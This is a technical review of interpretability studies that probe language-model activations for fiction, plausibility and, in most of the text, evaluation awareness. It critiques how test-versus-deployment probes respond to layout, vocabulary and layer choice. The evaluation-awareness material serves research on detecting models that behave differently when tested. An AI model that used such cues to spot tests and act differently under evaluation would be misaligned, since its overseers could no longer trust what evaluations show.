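To separate fiction from unfamiliarity, a study needs both well-known fiction and unfamiliar made-up content. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Its fictional statements are about places, medicines and words from existing works, for example "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Its synthetic statements contain names from a name generator, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Both kinds follow the same templates as the paper's true and false statements, which cover city locations, medical uses of drugs and definitions of words.

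The experiment covered sixteen models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers first trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false, fictional and synthetic ones, and from random vectors with statistics similar to those of real activations. They then relabeled one group, such as the fictional statements, as true and retrained the probe. The activations were the same both times, so any change in the probe came from the new labels. They measured how far the probe's direction rotated and how many true statements changed classification. Few changes mean that a probe can count the new group as true and still classify the old statements much as before.

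Their main probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap. They repeated the experiment with a difference-in-means probe. The table below shows the share of true statements that changed classification, pooled over the models. The percentages are recalculated from the paper's counts because a few of its printed totals don't match those counts.

| Statements | Maximum margin, synthetic relabelled | Maximum margin, fiction relabelled | Difference in means, synthetic relabelled | Difference in means, fiction relabelled |
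|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| Medical uses | 12.2% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 48.0% |
| Word definitions | 40.6% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 17.0% |

With the maximum-margin probe, relabelling the unfamiliar invented claims changed four to ten times as many classifications as relabelling familiar fiction. For word definitions, relabelling the invented claims often rotated the probe's direction by nearly 90 degrees. Dies and colleagues conclude that models represent familiar fiction stably, while unfamiliar claims that sound factual lie close to the boundary between true and not true.

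With the difference in means, fiction causes more changes than the synthetic statements in all three domains. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe, because adding a distant group to a class pulls the class average towards that group. Another of their results supports this explanation. When they relabelled only the statements that are true within the fiction ("Smallville is located in Kansas") and left the false ones ("Smallville is located in Virginia") in the other class, the changes with this probe fell to 1.4%, 1.0% and 5.3%. Both class averages then include fiction, so most of what the fictional statements have in common cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

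The reversal still matters because the difference in means is the most common probe in research on testing and deployment. If one class in the training set contains more fiction than the other, the resulting direction may mostly point towards fiction, regardless of how it is labelled.

Both sets of results make sense if fictional statements lie far from factual ones in the model's activations. Dies and colleagues also measured this more directly using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of values has to move to match another. For city locations, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for synthetic ones and 2.28 for fictional ones. The order was the same in the other two domains. Fictional statements were separate from the others in fourteen of the sixteen models, all except the two versions of Gemma-2-9B.

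The size of the gap is a little suspicious because, for cities and word definitions, fictional statements were further from the true ones than random vectors were, even though the statements were built from the same templates. A surface cue could be involved. True, false and synthetic statements had almost identical frequencies of letter pairs, while the fictional ones differed, especially the word definitions, whose vocabulary comes from Roald Dahl's books and the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. Dies and colleagues point out that cities had the smallest difference in spelling and the largest in activations. That is a good argument that spelling isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out other cues, such as the number of tokens in a name.

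They also assumed that the models knew the fictional names instead of checking. The models very likely know Bikini Bottom, but they are less likely to know a Dothraki noun. All their probes separate true from not true, so the results don't show how well a probe for fiction itself would work on new material. Given the distances, such a probe would probably do very well on these templates, but that would show little about how it would do on stories or role-play.

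### Possible and impossible events

The most careful evidence concerns plausibility. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, sort sentences into four modal categories, which describe whether an event could happen:

- Probable: possible and common, such as chilling a drink using ice.
- Improbable: possible but uncommon, such as chilling a drink using snow.
- Impossible: against some law of nature, such as chilling a drink using fire. It could still be true in a world with different laws.
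- Inconceivable: a conceptual error that makes no sense in any world, such as chilling a drink using yesterday.

For each pair of categories, the researchers took sentences that differ only in the words that change the category, recorded the activations at the final full stop and averaged the differences. They call the results of this standard difference-in-means method modal difference vectors. They chose the layer by cross-validation, using only the training sentences.

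To test a direction v, they took two new sentences, x⁺ from the category that v points towards and x⁻ from the other one, and counted the pair as correct if

a(x⁺) · v > a(x⁻) · v

Guessing gets half the pairs right. Like AUROC, this test needs no threshold.

The test sentences came from three other datasets and break different rules than the training sentences. The impossible training sentences violate physics, as in baking a cake inside a freezer, while some of the impossible test sentences violate biology, as in being born with two wings. The inconceivable training sentences misuse abstract nouns, and the inconceivable test sentences put objects in the role of people, as in "The laptop bought the teacher."

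Some pairs were also designed to rule out shallow cues. That laptop sentence has the same words as its probable partner, in a different order. In another dataset, the inconceivable sentence has a word that suits the topic and the merely improbable one doesn't. For example, a microscope funds scientific research in the inconceivable sentence, and a traveller funds it in the improbable one.

Lepori and colleagues' charts show that in models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal directions were as accurate as the probability the model assigned to each sentence, or more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat random directions and the directions along which activations vary most. On the pairs with the microscope and the traveller, sentence probability was systematically wrong, but the modal directions still worked. These comparisons guard against surface cues better than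 any of the experiments on testing and deployment described so far.

Smaller models gave mixed results, and for probable against inconceivable sentences the plain sentence probability did better than the directions.

The distinctions also appear in a consistent order. Models first separate inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Lepori and colleagues found this order across model sizes, from earlier to later layers, and during the training of OLMo-2-7B. A model could therefore recognise nonsense without being able to tell a fantasy from an unusual news item. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

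To compare the directions with human judgments, Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto three of them and trained a logistic regression to predict how people would categorise it. They left each sentence out of the training data before predicting it. Here are some of their examples, with estimates from Gemma-2-9B that the event is possible and the share of people who called it possible:

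| Event | People | From the directions | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Staying awake for five hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The authors chose these examples, but the directions also predicted people's answers better than the baselines did across three datasets. The most interesting row is the one about five days, where people split almost evenly and the directions' estimate falls between those for five hours and five years. So the directions do more than sort sentences into the experts' categories.

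For other sentences that people rated, scores on the probable-improbable direction correlate with how likely people think the event is, and scores on the impossible-inconceivable direction correlate with how easily people can picture the sentence. Adding the directions to the activations of two small models pushed their sentence completions towards the intended category, which is early evidence that the directions have some influence on the output.

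Lepori and colleagues describe their results as evidence that models represent the difference between "real life and mere fantasy". That description fits if fantasy means events that can't happen, but much fiction contains nothing impossible. Their main sentences describe single events without indicating whether someone is reporting or inventing them. A useful next step would be to put the sentence about the cake in the freezer into a fairy tale and into a recipe. If the score for impossibility stayed the same, the direction would presumably track the laws of the real world. If it fell in the fairy tale, the model would be adjusting to the world of the story, which would be some evidence of a fictional frame.

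A smaller experiment on contradictions shows how much probe results depend on the choice of comparison sentences. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, ran Gemma 3 4B on 85 statements derived from 17 philosophical cases, such as an object that is entirely red and not red at the same time. Probes separated coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, while classifiers based on length or wording got at most 0.54 and guessing would give 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two classes, so a large class can't dominate it.

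Lee kept all versions of a case together when splitting the data, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising a case from training. But every coherent statement was written as a control for an incoherent one, and the probe may have detected a difference in how the two groups were written. The model labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Lee suggests that the model may represent that something is wrong with a statement more readily than what kind of problem it is.

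### Make-believe in the conversation itself

None of these experiments keeps the content constant while changing whether the conversation is make-believe. *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering* (2025) comes close. It compares a question on its own with the same question after a role-play instruction to find sparse-autoencoder features that differ between the two. Each role has five wordings of the instruction, so the features are less likely to reflect one particular phrase. But the role is meant to improve the model's reasoning, and the user still wants the right answer. A feature found this way could therefore represent an assigned role without representing pretence.

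Some indirect evidence suggests that a frame can alter other readouts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a truth probe's scores could reverse during role-play-like conversations but changed much less after an explicit science-fiction story. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is about the same problem. Taking part in a fiction may therefore be quite different for a model from reading one, so a probe trained to distinguish stories from news reports might not detect role-play at all.

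### Are fiction and testing the same direction?

A model could have one direction for everything that isn't real, including stories and tests, or a separate direction for each. If the directions overlap, a monitor for evaluation awareness would raise false alarms whenever a user asked for a story, making it a poor choice for a chatbot that people use mainly for role-play.

No one seems to have published the cosine between a fiction direction and a testing direction, or how well a probe for one works on prompts for the other. Nguyen and colleagues' testing probe flagged most of their role-playing prompts, but those prompts are also deception tests, so a probe that detects only testing could have flagged them. Their probe also flagged the insider-trading transcripts, which have no fictional frame.

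Probes trained on true and false statements provide another indirect link. In Llama-3.3-70B, Nutter and colleagues found that such probes separated real from unreal entities fairly well, and Nguyen and colleagues found that one did the same for testing and deployment items. But the entity statements claim that something exists, so a truth probe can separate them by detecting whether the claim is true, even if the model has no direction for fiction, let alone one shared with testing.

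A direct experiment would be cheap. Researchers would need pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the events are invented, such as a request for a short story about a ferry losing power and a request for a summary of a real incident of the same kind. They would also need pairs that differ only in whether the prompt is a test. Subtracting the class averages gives a fiction direction f and a testing direction t for the same model and layer. The cosine of the angle between them is

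cos θ = (f · t) / (|f| |t|)

and it also determines how well the fiction probe works on the testing pairs. The gap between the average fiction scores of the test and deployment prompts is

f · t / |f| = |t| cos θ

so a cosine near zero means that the fiction probe gives the two classes nearly the same average score.

A fairer baseline than random directions would be the cosines between f and the directions for several unrelated distinctions, such as questions about cooking versus questions about sport. Two random directions in 8,000 dimensions have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, so directions for unrelated concepts can easily have a larger cosine.

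The decisive prompts are those on which the two labels disagree, such as the bedtime story and the factual benchmark question.

| Prompt | Fiction probe, if the directions are separate | Testing probe, if the directions are separate | Either probe, if there is one direction for "unreal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user's request for a bedtime story | High | Low | High |
| Factual benchmark question | Low | High | High |

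Role-play tests and ordinary factual requests from real users can't show whether the two directions are separate, because both probes should score high on the tests and low on the requests either way. The experiment would need a few hundred story requests and a few hundred benchmark questions, each set drawn from several sources because one source might have its own style.

The balance of the training data matters as well. Suppose a model represents fiction and testing completely separately, as two directions of equal length at right angles. Now suppose that 60% of the test prompts in the training set are role-plays, compared with 10% of the deployment prompts. Subtracting the averages gives

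t + (0.6 − 0.1) f = t + 0.5 f

which has a cosine of 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, with the fiction direction. The two properties would look related even though the model keeps them apart. To avoid this, the researchers would have to include the same share of fiction among the test prompts as among the deployment prompts, and the same share of tests among the fictional prompts as among the factual ones.

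## Which layers carry the distinction?

Most studies of testing and deployment build a probe at every layer and plot its AUROC against depth, in what is called a layer sweep. Papers usually report the layer where the plot peaks. Published peaks lie at almost every depth, from the first 2% of a model's layers to the last 3%. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between models, but much of it may come from how researchers build the probes and from noise, which can determine the highest point when the curve is flat. There is little to compare for fiction beyond Lepori and colleagues' finding about the order in which models separate nonsense, impossible events and improbable events.

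### What a layer sweep measures

A high AUROC at some layer means that the distinction is linearly readable there, but the information needed to make it may be present much earlier. Suppose test prompts have exactly one of two features, deployment prompts have both or neither, and layer 5 stores each feature as a 0 or a 1. The test prompts are then at (1,0) and (0,1), and the deployment prompts are at (0,0) and (1,1). The two numbers determine the class, but no straight line separates the classes. Both class means are (0.5, 0.5), so the difference-in-means vector is zero.

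If a later layer multiplies the two numbers and stores the product as a third coordinate, the test prompts become (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and the deployment prompts become (0,0,0) and (1,1,1). Projecting onto (1,1,−2) then gives 1 for both test prompts and 0 for both deployment prompts. In a sweep, the distinction would appear at the later layer, although that layer received no new information. A difference-in-means probe would do worse at that layer, with an AUROC of 0.75 (counting ties as half), because it points only along the third coordinate. The shape of the curve therefore depends on the type of probe as well as on the model.

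A distinction that a probe can read may also have no effect on the output, because later layers may never use it. Manek suggests testing this with activation patching, which means replacing an activation at one layer with the activation from another prompt and checking whether the output changes.

### Peaks in different models

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that earlier layers encode evaluation awareness more distinctly because their best probes came from layers 23 and 24 of 80, about 30% of the way through the model. They also cite the AUROC of 0.642 at layer 71, but that result comes from a different training set. Layer 71 was the best layer for that set, so probes trained on it at layers 23 and 24 scored no higher than 0.642. If anything, this is slight evidence against their conclusion. A useful comparison would be between layers 23 and 71 for a single training set.

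The best probes come from four training sets with very different questions, but they all work best at similar depths. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose every layer using the SAD oversight set, so the similarity may only reflect that set.

The curves differ in shape across the six models that Heidari and colleagues tested. Nemotron's last-token signal appears only in the earliest layers. The Olmo curves dip below 0.5 at several layers, so the direction from the same 16 pairs ranks deployment prompts higher at some layers and evaluation prompts higher at others. It's unclear where the five models other than Nemotron peak, because one appendix gives middle-to-late depth and another gives early-to-middle depth.

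An AUROC below 0.5 also affects which layers count as the peak. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over tokens in Nemotron, AUROC was about 0.55 to 0.6 in the early layers and about 0.3 in the middle and late layers. By plain AUROC, the peak is in the early layers. If the sign is ignored, the peak moves to the middle or late layers, because 0.3 is 0.2 away from chance and 0.6 is only 0.1 away.

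### Late peaks in small models, early peaks in large ones

Manek ran the largest comparison of depths, with 11 models from three families. He followed Nguyen and colleagues' procedure with the same 203 questions, building each direction at the answer letter and averaging each item's score over its tokens. He read the activations just before each layer's attention step, which brings in information from other tokens. He reports the peak as a relative depth, ℓ/L, where ℓ is the peak layer's number, counted from 1, and L is the number of layers.

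| Model | Relative depth of the peak |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.330 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.960 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.970 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.430 |

Manek describes this as a shift from late layers in small models to early layers in large ones, with Llama 3.2 as an exception. The smallest Qwen model doesn't fit either, and he suggests that the late peak first appears between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Across the six Qwen models, the rank correlation between size and peak depth is −0.54. Six values in random order would give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 30% of the time. Gemma has only three models, and the middle one has the deepest peak. The evidence for a shift is therefore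 mostly the extreme values of the two largest Qwen models.

He cautiously suggests that small models may detect tests through local or surface cues that become linearly separable only after a lot of processing, while large models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is accessible from early on. He also notes that a late peak could mean either that the model computes the feature late or that the feature is present earlier in a form a linear probe can't detect.

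When asked outright whether an item comes from a test, models with early peaks do better in the Qwen family but worse in the Gemma family. If an early peak did indicate a more abstract and accessible representation, they might be expected to do better in both. The 14B and 32B Qwen models answered 61.5% and 58.8% of the items correctly, compared with 49.2% and 47.5% for the 1.5B and 3B models. In the Gemma family, the 2B model, with a late peak, got 77.0%, and the 27B model, with the earliest peak of the three, got 50.7%. Manek concludes that the relationship depends on the family.

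Memorisation of test items could also explain odd results on a public dataset, so Manek checked for it in two ways. He gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 questions and compared its continuation with the real ending. The overlap was low for every model, between 0.11 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. He also measured how well the models predicted the text of the items compared with other items from the same benchmark, and every model predicted them less well. Noël objects that the second check compares multiple-choice questions with free-form text, so a difference in format could hide the effect of memorisation. The first check doesn't have that problem, and plain copying seems unlikely to have caused the depth pattern.

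### What a probe can read at the first layer

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the 14B model 48 layers. The most extreme value, 0.021, is 1/48, so the peak is at the first layer. Manek reads the activation before the attention step, so his probe there reads the input to the whole stack. At that point each token's activation is its embedding, a fixed vector that depends only on which token it is. The model hasn't combined any tokens yet. It hasn't recorded their positions either, because these models use rotary embeddings, which bring in position only inside the attention step, according to *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025).

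Writing e(t) for the embedding of token t, the score of a prompt with T tokens is then

s(x) = (1/T) · Σ e(tᵢ) · v̂

This sum is a weighted count of the tokens in the prompt, so two prompts with the same tokens in a different order always get the same score, as Lepori and colleagues' sentences about the teacher and the laptop would. Such a score can't reflect an abstract property of the whole prompt.

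The direction itself is stranger still. At the first layer, the activation of the answer letter is just the embedding of "A" or "B", whatever the question was. Let p be the share of the training pairs in which "A" is the answer that affirms a test. The mean for the affirming answers is p·e(A) + (1−p)·e(B), the mean for the denying answers is (1−p)·e(A) + p·e(B), and their difference is

v = (2p − 1) · (e(A) − e(B))

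Nguyen and colleagues balanced the letters, so p is close to one half and v is tiny. Dividing v by its length removes the small factor and leaves the direction from "B" to "A", or the reverse. The questions about evaluation don't affect this direction, so the first-layer probe measures only whether a prompt's tokens have embeddings more like "A" or "B". With an odd number of pairs, such as 203, p can't be exactly one half, but Noël counts 204 pairs in the released set, and an exactly even split of those would leave no direction.

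Such a probe can still get a good AUROC because the two halves of the SAD oversight set use different vocabulary. Noël found that a classifier given only word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" point to the testing half, and "write" and "me" to the deployment half. Almost any weighting of the vocabulary could pick up part of that difference.

The relative depth of 0.021 may not refer to the first layer. If Manek's code counts layers from 0, contrary to the formula in the paper, it refers to the input to the second layer. At least one entry in the table doesn't follow the formula. The table lists a relative depth of 0.560 for the long-context 7B Qwen model, but *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* gives that model 28 layers, which would put layer 15 at 0.536 and layer 16 at 0.571. Noël also mentions that two of the score files released with the two studies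 he reanalysed list layer counts that don't match the models' configurations.

Reading the second layer would support the abstract interpretation only a little. The answer letter would have gone through one attention step, but a model usually needs at least two to match a letter to its option. One step links the letter in the list to the option next to it, and another retrieves that option for the letter in the answer. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists 64 layers for the 32B model, so the peak at 0.031 of its depth is at the second layer, or the third if the count starts from 0. The direction there may therefore also contain little information about what the answers mean.

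Shuffling the tokens of each item in the SAD oversight set and scoring it again would show how much the early peaks depend on vocabulary. The score at the input to the first layer cannot change. If the AUROC at the next few layers also stayed about the same, the probe there would be responding mainly to which words occur, not to their combined meaning.

Manek concludes from the early peaks that making test prompts more intellectually demanding may do little to hide that they are tests, because the relevant signal comes before any complex processing. He recommends paying more attention to the surface properties of prompts. That advice holds up well under the vocabulary explanation, though for a different reason. If word choice drives the early peaks, harder reasoning problems in the same benchmark wording would not remove them.

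The early signal in Heidari and colleagues' results avoids this problem because they read the last token after adding the model's chat template, the standard markers around each turn. Every prompt formatted this way should end in the same token, so that token's embedding can't separate tests from deployment and gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Nemotron's AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers therefore has to come from information that attention moved to the last token. That information may still be crude, since a single attention step can average over the earlier tokens and produce something close to a word count.

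### How precisely a sweep locates the peak

Suppose a sweep of a 48-layer model on the SAD oversight set gives an AUROC of 0.75 at layer 2 and 0.74 at layer 40, with lower values everywhere else. With 200 items in each class, each value has a standard error of about 0.024. Both layers are scored on the same items, so their errors are partly shared. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is

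√(0.024² + 0.024² − 2 · 0.5 · 0.024²) = 0.024

The observed difference of 0.01 is less than half its standard error. Even if the true values were 0.75 and 0.74, layer 40 would score higher in about a third of new samples of the same size. The reported peak would then move by 38 of the 48 layers, while the reported AUROC would hardly change. Reducing the standard error to 0.005, half the observed difference, would take about 4,600 items in each class.

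Noël tested how much the best layer varies in Manek's results by repeatedly resampling the scored items and recording which layer scored highest each time. The peak moved across 26% of the layers in the median model and up to 83% in others. Depending on the model, between 1 and 11 different layers scored highest at least once. He attributes this to curves that are nearly flat at the top, and concludes that the depth "may well shift with scale" but that a peak located this imprecisely can't show it.

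That seems right for the pattern as a whole. In one model the peak moved over 83% of the stack, which is enough to turn a late peak into an early one. But in half of the models it moved over no more than 26%, and in at least one it didn't move at all, so some of the differences in the table may be reliable. We would need each model's range to tell which ones. For Qwen 7B, whose intermediate value makes the shift look gradual, Noël reports a range of over a third of the stack.

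Resampling the items also accounts for only one source of error, because it keeps the training questions, the tokens averaged over and the treatment of the sign fixed. A peak that is stable under resampling could still move if any of these changed. In Nemotron's curve, changing either the tokens or the treatment of the sign can move the peak to a different part of the model.

Noël recommends reporting how often each layer scores highest across the resamples instead of a single peak. Another option is to report every layer within one standard error of the highest score, which in the example above would include both layer 2 and layer 40. Noël had also recommended excluding the first and last layers from the search because they behave differently from the rest. He withdrew this advice after testing it on new prompt wordings, where the estimated effect on how reliably the scores compare models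 ranged from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. Excluding the input to the first layer still makes sense for claims about where a model represents testing, because no context is available there.

### Changes during training

Heidari and colleagues used the two Olmo 3 models to vary the training while holding the architecture fixed. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened a separation already present in the base models. The layer curves for supervised fine-tuning and the two stages after it mostly lie close together above the base curve, in no consistent order.

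The directions follow the same pattern, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between those three stages and much lower similarity to the base model. Heidari and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning is critical to how the models represent evaluation.

The 0.998 may have little to do with evaluation. If the later stages change most activations only slightly, the direction for any concept would stay almost the same. Comparing the directions for an unrelated distinction, such as cooking versus sport questions, across the same stages would show whether the evaluation direction is unusually stable.

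The gain from supervised fine-tuning could also have a cause unrelated to evaluation. A chat model starts its answer right after the last token of the template, so fine-tuning could train it to gather information about the prompt there. A base model has had little training on the template and may leave that information spread over the earlier tokens. If Heidari and colleagues used the template for the base models too, as their description of the prompts suggests, a probe on the last token would improve after fine-tuning even if the model as a whole contained no more information about testing than before. Repeating the base-model sweep with an average over all tokens would help separate the two explanations. If the base model then did about as well as the later stages, fine-tuning would mainly have moved the information to the token the probe uses.

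## Do probes respond to the situation or to the style of the prompt?

Beyond the first layer, a probe could detect a prompt's purpose as well as its words. Checking this requires prompts whose layout doesn't match their purpose. Devbunova assembled two kinds, tests that read like conversation and real users' questions laid out like exams.

### Crossing purpose with layout

The experiment uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four groups of prompts:

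| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | Items from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC, a set of school science questions | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark items |
| Free-form | Opening turns from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations |

To fill the top right cell, Devbunova sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of benchmark they suited, dropped those that suited none, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the rest. For MMLU-style items, Devbunova instructed DeepSeek-V3 to include exactly four answer options, preserve what the user wanted, and not mention an evaluation.

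Probes could have used length as a shortcut, since the benchmark items had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark items into 30 bins by length and drew as many ShareGPT messages as benchmark items for each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts in each of these two groups. The other two groups aren't matched by length. The rewritten messages are slightly longer, and the MuTual turns are shorter.

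Devbunova then trained two kinds of logistic regression on the last token's activation. One, here the two-cell probe, learned from the usual contrast between benchmark items and ShareGPT messages. The other, here the four-cell probe, learned from 80% of the prompts in all four groups, with purpose as the label. These are the shares that each probe classified as tests at layer 24:

| Prompts | Correct answer | Two-cell probe | Four-cell probe |
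|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark items | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual turns | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten ShareGPT messages | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The two-cell probe classifies the two groups it was trained to separate almost perfectly and gets the other two almost entirely wrong. At all five layers with published results, from 8 to 31, it flags 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten messages and none of the MuTual turns.

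Devbunova also checked whether formal language could explain the result. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the ShareGPT messages in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe still classified almost none of them as tests. With both the academic tone and the benchmark layout, it classified 88% to 91% as tests, slightly fewer than with the layout alone. So the layout matters much more than the tone, though the share of prompts above a threshold can miss smaller effects. For example, if chat messages score around 0, benchmark items around 1 and the threshold is 0.5, an academic tone could raise every score by 0.3 without changing any classifications. Comparing the average scores would show whether that happened.

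The probes may be especially sensitive to one part of the layout, the end of the prompt, because both read only the last token. Multiple-choice items usually end with an answer option, which chat messages rarely do. In an early version, some rewritten items contained material that gave away an answer, such as a filled-in answer field, and the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of them. After Devbunova removed this material, the figure rose to 94% or 95%. Repeating the experiment with the average over all tokens would show how much the results depend on the last line.

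### Why both errors occur together

The two errors look like separate failures, but a simple model of the activations produces both from one cause. Suppose that benchmark layout moves an activation by f from a common centre and free-form layout moves it by −f, while being a test moves it by c and being real use by −c. The four group averages are then

benchmark items: f + c

MuTual turns: −f + c

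ShareGPT messages: −f − c

rewritten messages: f − c

A difference-in-means probe trained on benchmark items against ShareGPT messages gets the direction 2(f + c), with its threshold at zero. Leaving out the positive factor of 2, the rewritten messages score

(f − c) · (f + c) = |f|² − |c|²

and the MuTual turns score the exact opposite, |c|² − |f|². If layout changes the activations more than purpose does, both groups end up on the wrong side. With |f| = 3 and |c| = 2, for example, the rewritten messages score 5 and the MuTual turns −5, even though purpose has a substantial effect on the activations.

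The two-cell probe's failure therefore shows that layout outweighs purpose. The model may still represent purpose, and Devbunova doesn't claim otherwise. Training on all four groups should help, because subtracting the average of the two real-use groups from the average of the two test groups cancels f and leaves 2c. Logistic regression weights the examples differently, but it also gains nothing from using layout once layout no longer predicts the label.

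### Are the rewritten messages still real use?

The 94.5% counts as an error because the label records where each message came from. But most readers would assume that a question with four answer options and no sign of who asked it came from an exam. Likewise, the opening line of a conversation gives little sign that it comes from a test.

The model seems to make the same mistake when asked directly. Nayan and colleagues gave Devbunova's prompts to 32 models and asked each whether a prompt came from an evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, classified more than 90% of the real benchmark items correctly but almost none of the rewritten messages, so it was labeling nearly everything in benchmark layout a test. Its AUROC over the whole dataset was 0.491, and the best model reached only 0.622.

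The two-cell probe fails to detect where prompts came from, but it could still correctly measure whether the model classifies a prompt as a test, if that classification depends mostly on layout. A developer who wants to know whether a model will treat a prompt as a test might prefer such a probe to one that identifies the prompt's true source. But the results don't show that the probe measures the model's classification, because a probe that only detected answer options would make the same errors.

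### What the four-cell probe may have learned

The success of the four-cell probe is harder to explain. If the text of a rewritten message gives no sign that a real user wrote it, a probe that classifies 92.8% of these messages correctly must be using some other difference. The most likely one is the source of the prompts, since every real-use prompt comes from ShareGPT, directly or through DeepSeek-V3, and every free-form test comes from MuTual.

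A message's source could still be detectable after rewriting in several ways. Chatbot users ask about different topics than school exams cover, and rewriting was supposed to keep the topic. DeepSeek-V3 may write multiple-choice questions in a recognisable style. The MuTual turns are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the opening line of a dialogue differs from a request to an assistant. There may also be leakage. Each rewritten message has an original in another group, so unless the 80/20 split kept the two together, the probe could have been trained on one version and tested on the other.

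Nayan and colleagues have some evidence that models can distinguish real benchmark items from imitations. In an exploratory analysis of Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, they found a sparse autoencoder feature with an average activation of 12.3 on real benchmark items, but only 1.7 on the rewritten messages in the same layout. Its average was 0.04 on the MuTual turns, so it can't represent testing in general. They associate it with the way benchmarks phrase statements. A probe could use such a feature to recognise the rewritten messages, and something quite different to recognise MuTual.

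An easy control would be to retrain the four-cell probe with a meaningless label, putting benchmark items and ShareGPT messages in one class and the other two groups in the other. In the simple model above, both classes would have an average of zero and no linear probe could separate them. But real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the four datasets will probably form four clusters that a linear probe can split into any two classes. If the retrained probe also reached nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out 20%, the accuracy in the table would not be evidence that the original probe had learned to detect testing.

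The held-out 20% comes from the same datasets as the training prompts, so it can't settle the matter. Prompts from new sources could, provided that people can tell what each one is for:

| New prompts | If the probe detects purpose | If it detects the source |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in which real users paste an exam question and ask for help with it | Real use | Probably test |
| Conversational test items from several datasets other than MuTual | Test | No consistent answer |
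| Benchmark items reworded by DeepSeek-V3 | Test | Real use, if the probe recognises DeepSeek-V3's wording |

Another option is to have one writer produce every prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses one language model to generate a contrastive set of 300 prompts, balanced between sterile, test-like content and layout cues such as multiple-choice delimiters. This removes the difference in source, although the model's tests may be exaggerated versions of real ones. Donnelly and colleagues control for layout in the model's own reasoning instead of in prompts. They train some of their probes to distinguish the sentence in which a model first mentions a test from sentences of matching length and format in reasoning that never mentions one. This rules out layout as an explanation but not vocabulary, because only one of the two classes mentions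 tests.

Nayan and colleagues also tested probes that were not trained on any of Devbunova's datasets. They built directions for ten Gemma models from separate contrastive pairs, following the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and scored them on the four groups. The best layers had AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.75, with an average of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the same models on the SAD oversight set. This is better evidence than the 80/20 split, because the probes could not have learned to recognize MuTual prompts during training. But the researchers chose each model's best layer by its score on the test prompts, and the average AUROC over all layers was close to 0.5 for most of the models. The directions could also be separating ShareGPT material from everything else for reasons unrelated to testing.

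### Harmful requests and deception tests

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Neither probe classified any of them as a test. This seems to conflict with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, whose probe flagged between 37% and 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests.

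Both results can be right, because the studies used different models, training data and safety tests. A harmful request in AdvBench is typically one plain instruction, like one a user might type into a chatbot. The deception tests include long transcripts and multiple-choice questions with special answer tags, and the set with the lowest rate is the one Nguyen and colleagues describe as more concise. If both probes mainly respond to layout and length, they should classify the harmful requests as real use, but not most of the deception tests.

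The two kinds of probe were also trained on different things. Devbunova's was trained to detect the look of exam questions, so even if it did this perfectly, there would be no reason to expect it to flag a request for a phishing email. Nguyen and colleagues trained theirs on answers about whether the model is under evaluation, which could in principle carry over to tests of any kind.

Thresholds may account for some of the gap. A probe can rank every harmful request above every chat message and still flag none of the requests if the threshold is too high. A probe could therefore reach the AUROCs above 0.7 that Heidari and colleagues found for honesty tests and still flag very few prompts. For the safety sets, Devbunova reports only the share of prompts flagged.

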